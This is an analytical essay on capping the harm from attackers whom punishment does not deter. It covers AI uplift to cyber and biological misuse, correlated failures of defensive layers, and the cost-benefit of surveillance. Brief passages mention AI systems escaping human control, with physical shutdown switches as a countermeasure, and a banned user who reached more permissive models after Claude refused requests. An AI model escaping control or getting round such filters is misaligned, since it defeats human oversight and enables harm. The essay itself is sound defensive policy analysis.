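In nuclear strategy, limiting damage can make war more likely. Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds 100 interceptors that can each stop one missile. The interceptors are nearly useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles get through. But if the state strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles, the interceptors can stop the remaining 100. The state may therefore believe it can attack without suffering retaliation, which gives its rival a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis.

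The objection that defenses can undermine deterrence has little force against defenses aimed at private attackers, though it is a good objection to some missile defenses. Nuclear peace depends on each state's ability to punish the other, but no government depends on its citizens' ability to kill millions of people, so nothing useful is lost when air filters or vaccines take that ability away.

The objection is stronger when the same defenses protect a state from its own weapons. A government that had secretly vaccinated its population could release a pathogen with less fear of it spreading back home. Defenses that other countries share are much less dangerous because they also protect the target. This is a reason, apart from any humanitarian one, to publish vaccine designs and help poorer countries improve their defenses.

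Being able to survive a biological or cyber attack might make nuclear war less likely. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* criticizes governments for vaguely threatening nuclear retaliation against serious non-nuclear attacks. Nuclear deterrence has so far relied on a good deal of luck, and on clear attribution and clear signals, which biological and cyber attacks often lack. A country that could absorb such an attack would have less reason to threaten nuclear retaliation and more time to find out who was responsible.

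## People whom punishment does not deter

Some people break rules whatever the penalty, and capping the damage from each violation does not by itself reduce their number. The harm they do under light enforcement depends on how many there are, how many can carry out an attack, and how high the cap is.

### Three groups

The first group wants mass destruction. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* gives the example of RISE, a 1970s Chicago group that planned to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally conscious revolutionaries. Others might believe that life is nothing but suffering and that only human extinction can end it. The article calls such motives "by no means common among terrorists".

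People in the second group may not want a catastrophe, but they are indifferent to punishment. Some expect to die in the attack, and others are too deluded to think about prison. Bostrom includes delusions and mental illness among the motives that might lead someone to destroy a city. He also mentions extortionists, but most of them do care about punishment, because a ransom is of little use to someone who is dead or in prison.

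The third group causes harm by accident. Penalties can make careless people more careful, but they have little effect on people who believe their actions are safe. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. As Bostrom recounts, the fallout poisoned people on downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

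Some people also contribute to a weapon without knowing it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on misuse of its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic mentions the Soviet Biopreparat program, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Surveillance would do little to prevent accidents. Cameras at Castle Bravo would have shown scientists doing what their government had asked. A harm ceiling applies to all three groups. An air filter, for example, removes a germ whether someone released it or it escaped from a laboratory.

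### Ease and severity

Bostrom holds that a technology endangers civilization if it makes extreme harm moderately easy or moderate harm extremely easy. He counts the loss of a city as moderate harm. He imagines that anyone could build a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. One person still couldn't devastate civilization, because it would be very hard to take hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people might each destroy one city. A pathogen that could kill billions would be a danger even if it were much harder to make, since only one group would have to succeed.

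The death toll depends on the number of attacks as well as on the cap on damage per attack. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them attacks once and kills 1,000 people, 8 million die. If only one in a thousand of them is capable of such an attack, eight attackers kill 8,000 people.

| Capable attackers | Deaths if each kills 1,000 | Deaths if each kills 100,000 | Deaths if each kills 10 million |
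|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,000 | 800,000 | 80 million |
| 80 | 80,000 | 8 million | 800 million |
| 8,000 | 8 million | 800 million | everyone |

If a new tool makes ten times as many people capable of an attack, defenders have to cut the maximum damage per attack to a tenth to keep total damage the same.

Attacks can also inspire more people to become attackers. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind, everybody would know it was possible and more people would be tempted to try it. If each attack inspires 0.5 others on average, there will be twice as many attacks in total as there would be without imitation. With an average of 0.8, there will be five times as many, as in an outbreak with a reproduction number of 0.8.

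How much a ceiling helps also depends on how rare large attacks are compared with small ones. Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none, while a very few, such as those of September 11, 2001, kill thousands. Suppose 10,000 attacks kill one person each, and attacks become 25 times rarer whenever the death toll rises tenfold. Then 400 attacks kill ten people each, for 4,000 deaths, and 16 attacks kill 100 each, for 1,600 deaths. Small attacks would account for most of the deaths, so a ceiling would save relatively few lives.

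Now suppose that attacks become only five times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths per attack. Attacks that kill ten people cause 20,000 deaths in total, those that kill 100 cause 40,000, and those that kill 1,000 cause 80,000. The total across all attacks then depends mostly on where the ceiling is. Terrorism with guns and bombs has probably been closer to the first pattern, but the worry is that biotechnology could produce the second.

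### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, is the best-documented group that wanted mass destruction and tried to cause it. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured (Zanders 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*).

The sect also tried to make biological weapons, but failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological weapons program as the most extensive discovered so far outside any government. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that this failure has received far less attention than the sect's chemical attacks and bizarre beliefs. The main study is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, which draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates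 Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, stresses that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" and that reading about it is not enough.

Al-Qaeda had similar ambitions. Bostrom writes that both groups sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But no private group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon, and al-Qaeda carried out its deadliest attack with hijacked airliners.

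After the Tokyo attack, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) compares such forecasts with the following 25 years, in which no attack on the predicted scale took place. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) similarly find that several violent groups have shown interest in threatening humanity's survival, but that their ambition "historically vastly outweighed their capability".

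According to *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography of research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, people on both sides of the debate about attacks with these weapons cite Aum Shinrikyo. Skeptics say the sect's difficulties show how hard such attacks are. The other side can answer that the sect came close enough to success to be worrying and kept trying. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it.

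In the three decades after 1995, no private group killed 1,000 people with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. If such attacks happened once a decade on average, the chance of going 30 years without one would be about 5 percent, so the rate was probably lower. If the world had 8,000 undeterrable people throughout that time, a rate below one attack a decade means each had, on average, less than a 1 in 80,000 chance of succeeding in a given year.

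This could be because there are far fewer than 8,000, because hardly any of them are competent, or because the police stop most of the competent ones. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right. Better tools will not change much if hardly anyone wants to kill on this scale, but they could be disastrous if thousands of people want to and lack only the skill.

### AI and the number of capable attackers

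AI mainly affects skill. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). In the multiplication above, the number of willing people stays about the same and the share of them who are capable rises.

The evidence for this is clearest in computer crime. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". A politically motivated hacker, several separate criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, each campaign would have required many skilled people. In one case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about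 200 of its customers.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in "orchestration", roughly how well they coordinate the AI's work, rather than in technical skill.

On November 3, 2026, the head of the NCSC warned that Britain might soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses (Alexander Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers were combining hacking software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold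 access to commercial ones.

The NCSC added that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is fairly encouraging for supporters of harm ceilings, because the known defenses still worked as attacks increased, although many organizations had not put them in place.

Most of these attackers wanted money or secrets, so their attacks are evidence that AI makes people more capable, but not that it has helped people who want to kill millions. Evidence for that has to come from biology, and it is weaker. Anthropic describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All of them were working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The New York Times, in *Anthropic says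 it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that users do not announce "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to kill everybody.

Anthropic considers open malice a sign that somebody is not very sophisticated, since competent people can make their requests look like ordinary science. If so, a company's filters will tend to catch incompetent plotters and miss some of the capable ones. Anthropic's filters did restrict a scientist who was studying bird flu to its weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. But in another case, the operator of a platform for researchers regained access within days of a ban, and then used more permissive models for requests that Claude would have refused.

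Even effective restrictions on the best models may not work for long. In June 2026, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

AI may also help attackers learn from failure. Aum Shinrikyo kept trying after its failures but never got its biological weapons to work. A weapons team in Yemen, described in Anthropic's report, test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working weapon.

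In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), the bioengineering researcher Jason Kaelber says he thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people modify existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. He rejects both the fear that AI will invent a virus that ends civilization and the view that it adds nothing to what experts can already do. He also thinks nobody can make a virus without buying from the biology supply chain, but he expects the necessary team to keep shrinking. In the related field of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025.

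If Kaelber is right, someone planning a biological attack still has to get past suppliers, who do respond to penalties. But the skeptics' best evidence comes from a time when attackers had to learn the skills themselves or recruit people who had them. If AI raised the share of capable people from one in a thousand to one in ten, the eight attackers would become 800. At 1,000 deaths each, the toll would rise from 8,000 to 800,000.

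### Stopping people who do not fear punishment

A low cap on damage can discourage some of these people, because it stops them from achieving their aim. RISE wanted to replace humanity, so it would have had little reason to release a germ that could infect only a few hundred people. The cap may not discourage someone who wants to die and kill others too.

The police can also stop people whom punishment does not deter, if they learn of an attack in advance. Someone planning an attack often needs help, and any helper may warn the authorities. If each accomplice independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so, a plotter with two accomplices has a 19 percent chance of exposure, and one with ten has a 65 percent chance. Someone who works alone may still worry a relative or neighbor enough that they call the police.

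AI makes plots less likely to be reported, because a plotter who uses it in place of nine accomplices has nine fewer people who might go to the police. The company that runs the AI can partly make up for this by reporting plots itself. Anthropic, for example, says it passed information from its investigations to the authorities where appropriate. But a plotter can avoid this kind of chokepoint monitoring by running an open model on a private computer.

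Arresting plotters after a smaller offense also works, because prison confines even people who did not fear it. Attackers often commit other crimes first, such as theft, fraud or a trial attack. If a plot requires four such offenses and the police have a 20 percent chance of making an arrest after each one, they will stop 59 percent of plotters before the main attack. Aum Shinrikyo had used such weapons before the Tokyo attack, according to the page introducing the study by Danzig and colleagues. If the police had arrested the people responsible after an earlier attack, they might have prevented the one in Tokyo.

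So far, AI seems to have helped attackers break in more than it has helped them hide. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report ran a large operation to steal passwords and access keys, but exposed the address of one of his own servers and some of his login details. Martin reports that the NCSC also finds the new hacking tools "noisy" and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier.

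While a dangerous technique is still difficult, governments can also screen the people able to use it. Bostrom thinks closer checks on applicants to certain laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk in the first few years after a discovery. If 100,000 people had the necessary skills and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being undeterrable, the expected number of dangerous insiders would be 0.1. The real number could be higher, because someone who wants to cause a catastrophe has a reason to apply to these laboratories.

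Governments may also influence how many people are undeterrable. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates many such people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence for it. It suggests that harsh surveillance could produce some of the people it is meant to stop.

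Preventing radicalization is worth more once defenses reliably limit the damage from each attack. Bostrom expected little from reducing the number of people whom punishment does not deter, but with such a limit, half as many attackers would mean about half as many deaths.

Most of these methods need time and some visible activity. Five people working on a weapon for a year have to buy things, and they may quarrel, make mistakes or break smaller laws. Someone who could make Bostrom's kitchen-sink bomb alone in an afternoon might give the police no warning.

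## Whether the worst case can really be bounded

When an attacker gives the police no warning, the cap on damage may be the only protection left, so it matters whether the cap is reliable. Some caps are reliable because there is too little dangerous material in one place to do more damage, while others depend on defenses that usually work but sometimes fail.

### Physical limits and good odds

A plant that stores one ton of a toxic gas can't release more than one ton, whatever an intruder does. Engineers can estimate how many people one ton would kill in the worst weather, and that number is a true upper limit. Another plant may keep 100 tons behind valves, alarms and a containment wall that stop 99 leaks out of 100. This equipment makes the worst case less likely, and the plant may have the better safety record, but its worst case is still the harm that 100 tons can do.

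Rare failures can account for most of the harm. If defenses limit deaths to 1,000 in each of 99 attacks, but one more attack kills a million people, that attack causes 91 percent of the deaths.

Many numbers that look like upper limits are averages. For example, 100 initial infections at a reproduction number of 0.8 would lead to 500 cases on average, but a few in a hundred such outbreaks would pass 700 even if the number of people each patient infects varied only by chance. The totals would vary more if most patients infected nobody and a few infected many.

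In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends physical and mathematical limits as a defense against AI systems that escape human control. People may not be able to outsmart such a system, but they can build power plants with shutdown switches that only a human can physically operate.

Physical limits on damage are harder to find when the danger copies itself, as a pathogen or computer worm does, because the amount an attacker releases is a poor guide to the eventual damage. Computer owners can at least keep some backups offline, where an intruder on the network can't reach them. People can't stay isolated from each other for long, so the limits on damage from biological attacks are mostly statistical.

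### Layers that fail together

The usual way to make a statistical defense more reliable is to add layers. If three defenses each fail one time in 20 and their failures are independent, all three will fail one time in 8,000 (1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20).

Layers of protection often don't fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event or flaw that defeats several layers together, such as a power cut that stops a building's air filters and its germ detectors. If each of three layers fails one time in 20, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that all three share, that cause alone defeats all three one time in 200 (1/10 × 1/20). The remaining failures, if independent, coincide only about one time in 11,000, which adds little to the total.

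A fourth layer with the same weakness would not help much, because the shared cause would still make every layer fail one time in 200. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would help far more, since all three layers would then fail together about one time in 1,600.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if they always fail in the same situations. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses overlap. They would often put more effort into a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons from the others.

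Layers can also fail together without a shared flaw, because some problems are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

The effect can be large. Suppose three defenses each stop nine of ten kinds of attack, but each independently fails half the time against the tenth kind. If all ten kinds are equally common, each defense fails one time in 20. Multiplying those failure rates suggests that all three will fail together one time in 8,000, but they actually do so one time in 80, because they are all weak against the same kind of attack. An attacker who knows this will use only that kind and get past all three defenses one time in eight, a thousand times as often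 as the multiplication suggests.

Ghanem worries that companies increasingly use similar AI models to write software, defend it and search it for flaws, so the models may all miss the same flaws. Buying them from different vendors may not help if the vendors trained them on the same public code. Ghanem proposes measuring how much the models' blind spots overlap. If a testing model misses 5 percent of the flaws that researchers plant in a program, but 20 percent of those introduced by the model that wrote it, the two models share blind spots. Nobody has measured this across all three roles, so Ghanem presents the claim as a hypothesis. Mathematical proofs and other tools that work differently can catch flaws the models miss, at least for the kinds of flaw those tools cover.

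Defenses that act at different stages are more likely to fail for different reasons. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes avoiding a harmful act, defending against it and remedying the damage. A company worried about fraudulent emails could hide its employees' contact details, train them to recognize fakes, and keep misleading documents on its servers in case a thief gets in. A thief who fooled an employee with a well-written email still wouldn't know which documents were real.

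### Errors in the safety analysis

A calculation of this kind can itself be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

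In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The same correction applies to the three layers. Suppose an analysis concludes that all three fail together one time in 8,000. If there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and they actually fail together one time in ten, the overall rate is about one in 900.

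Almost any correction to an estimate as low as one in a billion will raise it, although an error in estimating a moderate probability could just as easily have made the estimate too high.

People can also get a physical limit wrong, because a limit on dangerous material works only if they know which materials are dangerous. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a form of lithium that supplied most of the explosion's energy.

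Long safety arguments are especially likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States put the chance of a certain planet-destroying accident at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that something was wrong. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The original experts missed this significant gap, and the accelerator ran for five years before Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

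The best protection against a mistake in the main argument is a separate one that would still hold if the first failed. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. In case that was wrong, they also argued, from the survival of certain dense stars, that stable black holes would grow too slowly to matter. A one-ton limit on toxic gas needs less support, because the argument for it is short and an inspector can check most of it by looking at the tank.

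Past losses can also make a ceiling seem lower than it is. Losses have a *heavy tail* if very large ones, though rare, are common enough to dominate the total or to break earlier records by a wide margin. Suppose the overall rate of attacks stays the same, and attacks become five times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths. The worst attack of the next 50 years then has a one-in-six chance of killing at least ten times as many people as the worst of the last 50. If attacks become 25 times rarer instead, the chance is one in 26. Fifty years without a huge attack is therefore weak evidence that defenses have made one impossible.

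### How HAWK lost its strength

Attackers search for mistakes deliberately, and AI has made the search faster. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that must resist future quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer verify where a message or program came from. On May 14, 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* named HAWK among nine schemes that had reached the third round after 18 months of evaluation.

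On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover a key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

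Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack. Its designers could have restored its security with larger keys, but the scheme would then have been too inefficient to compete, so they withdrew it.

The weakness was less surprising to people who had followed earlier attempts. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK co-designer Leo Ducas says three or four earlier attacks came very close. A person reached similar results later in the same week as the AI. Ducas also says the team knowingly took a risk by designing for maximum efficiency, and went "one step too far".

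AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, has a larger safety margin. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds. Claude sped up the best known attack on a weakened seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack remains completely impractical, and the full cipher is unaffected. Designers of a harm ceiling should leave a similar margin, so that an unexpected advance by attackers doesn't immediately cause a catastrophe.

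HAWK is encouraging in one respect, because public review exposed the weakness before anyone relied on it. But cryptographers publish their designs and invite anyone to try to break them, and few hospitals or electricity companies do anything comparable. Their defenses may therefore contain weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

### Whether AI favors the defender

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) analyzes what happens when both sides invest more. In one of its models, a program contains ten vulnerabilities, and the attacker and defender each find some at random. The defender fixes the ones it finds, so the attacker can use only those it found and the defender missed.

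If each side finds *n* of the ten vulnerabilities, the attacker can expect to have *n* × (10 − *n*)/10 usable ones. That comes to 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and zero if both find all ten. Greater investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, when they mostly find different flaws, and the defender later, when the defender has found nearly all of them.

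Physical defenses can follow the same pattern. A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go around it, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. Doubling the wall's length to cover the whole border could make it far more than twice as useful.

Missile defense is probably an exception. If a defender fires one interceptor at each missile and half the interceptors miss, five missiles get through in an attack of ten, and 50 get through in an attack of 100. To stop every missile, the defender would have to fire so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

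Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. Whether the worst case from a pathogen can be bounded probably depends on the defense. A city has a finite number of buildings and could put good air filters in all of them. A vaccine against only one germ is an incomplete defense, because the attacker can choose another.

Their model also assumes that no new vulnerabilities appear, but companies constantly release new software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites researcher Andrew Lohn's prediction that AI will leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, though it may also help them design safer products.

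Reducing the number of usable flaws doesn't necessarily limit the harm they can do. In the SolarWinds attack, one compromised piece of software reached about 18,000 customers and nine US federal agencies. A defender who finds 99 flaws out of 100 may still suffer a disaster if the last one gives access to every system. To cap the damage, defenders must find practically every flaw or limit how far an intruder can get with any one of them.

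AI has made software vulnerabilities much easier to find. According to Ghanem, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities in the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost all the software the company tried it on. People now struggle to check and repair flaws as quickly as models discover them.

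Repairs have also become more urgent. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers took about two months on average to exploit a newly published flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. Some now exploit flaws before anyone has published them. A software company with good AI tools may be able to repair flaws that quickly, but a hospital that must schedule every interruption to its computers may not.

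The need to keep systems running doesn't always give attackers an advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that when AI agents attacked and defended computers in contests, the two sides did about equally well if defenders had to keep their services available. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that an attacker may need only one critical flaw but usually has to take several steps after finding it, and defenders may notice any of those steps.

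Defenders can benefit when attackers use similar AI models to theirs. If each side independently finds five of a system's ten vulnerabilities and the defender fixes its five in time, the attacker can expect to have 2.5 usable ones left. If both run the same model and find the same five, the attacker has none. A shared blind spot makes layers of defense less reliable, but it also keeps an attacker with the same model from finding some of the flaws the defender missed.

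Some optimists appeal to history. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok 2023) bases its title claim on the lack of a clear long-run trend in death rates from conflict, despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that conflict deaths do not measure how easy it is to attack. The objection is strong because nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, yet no country has used one in war since 1945.

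In software, the long-run prospects look fairly good for defenders who can make repairs quickly. The prospects look worse in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

### The state of the defenses in 2026

Bengio and colleagues sort defenses by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover or help society adapt afterwards. Defenses against biological attacks include DNA screening, early detection, stockpiles of medicine and international agreements. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against threats involving AI. Many of the measures are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation.

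Funding is uneven too. The UK AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million for grants to protect societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but some of that money is for other causes.

A country's resilience is hard even to assess. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, tried out a set of indicators on Australia. They found several things the country could improve, such as its medical stockpiles, but had no standard for deciding whether its overall preparation was adequate. Many of their sources ranked countries against each other, which doesn't show whether even the highest-ranked country could withstand a serious attack.

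Estonia has one of the more developed approaches to limiting damage from cyberattacks. It suffered a national-scale attack in 2007 and has defended itself against a much larger adversary ever since. Raieste and colleagues, a group of Estonian officials, business people and academics, want to make attacks "non-decisive", so that an incident doesn't paralyze the country and the attacker loses more than it gains. They do not expect to keep every attacker out.

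The plan begins with a "Minimum Viable State", the handful of functions whose loss would endanger lives, the financial system, public order or the government's ability to work. The government chooses these functions in advance and rehearses a fallback for each. If an attack disables a bank's main payment system and a separate one takes over, people can still buy food.

This approach limits what people lose when a defense fails, so not every defense has to hold. But the fallbacks must not share the main system's weaknesses. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work. The approach is also less helpful in biology, because a government can't bring back people who have died the way it can restore a database from a backup.

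### Tests that would justify confidence

Ordinary testing can show that a defense usually works, but showing that failures are extremely rare takes many more trials. To be 95 percent confident that a defense fails less than one time in 20, testers need about 60 trials without a failure. For one time in 200, they need about 600, and for one time in 8,000, about 24,000. Staging 24,000 realistic attacks on a city's hospitals is impractical. If the defense has three layers, testers can check each one separately, but they would then have to assume that the layers fail independently.

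Exercises are more useful if their organizers look for connections between layers. They might cut the power, shut down the main network and keep a third of the staff at home on the same day. A hospital may discover that its backup computers and emergency telephones depend on the same cable. It can then fix that problem, although the exercise won't yield a precise failure rate.

Other tests should be adversarial. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess a risk as objectively as possible while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two then repeatedly criticize each other's work. For a harm ceiling, the opposing team should have the best available AI and be free to choose its method, because testers who use only last year's attacks will miss those a determined opponent would choose. Testers should also track near misses, since a defense that several teams have almost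 broken probably needs a larger margin.

Published failure data would let outsiders check whether the layers are independent. A record that each of three alarms failed 5 percent of the time is much more useful if it includes the dates, which show whether the alarms failed together. Several large AI companies have signed a European code that commits them to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A regulator can learn from such reports, but other organizations with the same weakness need to see the details too.

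Where a physical limit is possible, it reduces the need for this testing. Inspectors can weigh the chemicals at a plant or check that a backup has no network connection. They still have to return, because a manager may later find it convenient to store more chemicals than the limit allows or connect the backup to a network.

Supporters of harm ceilings can reply that total preventive surveillance would have to meet the same standards and has been tested even less. Nobody has built Bostrom's Panopticon, so nobody knows how many plotters it would miss. If the same software analyzed everyone's video, a trick that fooled it once might work anywhere in the world. Its designers might calculate a tiny failure rate, but by Ord and colleagues' reasoning, the chance that the calculation is wrong could easily be larger.

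Realistic trials would also be difficult. Plots to destroy a city are so rare that officials would have to hire people to act like plotters, and the hired people might not behave like real ones. Ordinary flu tests air filters and disease monitoring to some extent every winter, but this provides little evidence of how well they would work against a germ that someone had chosen to defeat them.

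## How low the ceiling must fall

Surveillance would miss some plotters, and some attacks would do harm despite defenses. A society considering whether to tolerate some violations therefore has to decide how much damage each one may do. That limit depends on how many violations succeed and what it would take to stop more of them.

### The break-even ceiling

*Break-even analysis* is a way to judge a safety measure when nobody knows how much harm it prevents. The analyst works out how much harm the measure would have to prevent to be worth its cost, and considers whether that is plausible. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied the method to American homeland security, on which governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than before September 11, 2001. That figure leaves out private spending and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in *Slate* they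 call it very conservative.

Their example was a vehicle bombing that failed in New York's Times Square in 2010. In Nieman Watchdog they estimate that it might have killed a dozen people and done $100 million of damage, counting the deaths. At that level of damage, the spending equals the losses from 750 attacks a year. They give a figure of 1,667, more than four a day, which is the result if the extra spending stops only 45 percent of attacks. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* uses the same kind of calculation and concludes that the increase was probably too large.

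The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) calculates that if saving a life is worth $15 million, the $72 billion the US government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016 would need to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to pay off. Islamist terrorists had killed about seven people a year in the US since the September 11 attacks.

The gap between 4,800 and seven is not decisive, because seven is the toll with the spending in place. That toll is also weak evidence about rare, very large attacks. Removing a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 48 million people would prevent 4,800 deaths a year on average, but fifteen years of small attacks could not show whether the spending had removed that risk.

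Mueller and Stewart fix the harm from one attack and solve for the number of attacks. To find how low a harm ceiling must be, one can fix the number of attacks and solve for the harm. Shavell's measure of social welfare subtracts both the harm people do and the cost of enforcement. The yearly cost of an enforcement regime is therefore *C* + *nH*, where *C* is what the regime costs to run, *n* is the number of violations that succeed each year, and *H* is the harm from each. If a strict regime costs more than a light one but lets fewer violations succeed, their total costs are equal when

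H = (C<sub>strict</sub> − C<sub>light</sub>) / (n<sub>light</sub> − n<sub>strict</sub>).

This value of *H* is the *break-even ceiling*. If defenses hold the harm from each violation below it, the light regime is cheaper overall.

The formula assumes that every successful violation does as much harm as the defenses allow. If the average violation does half that much, the ceiling can be twice as high. *C* should also cover more than the police budget. Polinsky and Shavell include what people spend to avoid causing harm and the cost of punishing offenders. The cost of the defenses cancels out if both regimes use the same ones.

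### Three regimes compared

Bostrom puts the price of total surveillance at $140 per person, or $1.12 trillion a year. The other figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that total surveillance leaves 0.1 successful attacks a year, and that light enforcement leaves two and adds no cost. Surveillance then prevents 1.9 more attacks a year than light enforcement, so the break-even ceiling is $1.12 trillion divided by 1.9, or about $590 billion per attack. At $10 million per death, that is about 59,000 deaths.

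There may be less room for light enforcement than this comparison suggests, because it omits a third option. Suppose chokepoint monitoring costs $50 billion a year and leaves 0.5 successful attacks. It is then cheaper overall than light enforcement once an attack can kill more than about 3,300 people ($50 billion / 1.5 = $33 billion). Total surveillance is cheaper than chokepoint monitoring only if an attack can kill more than about 267,000 ($1.07 trillion / 0.4 = $2.7 trillion).

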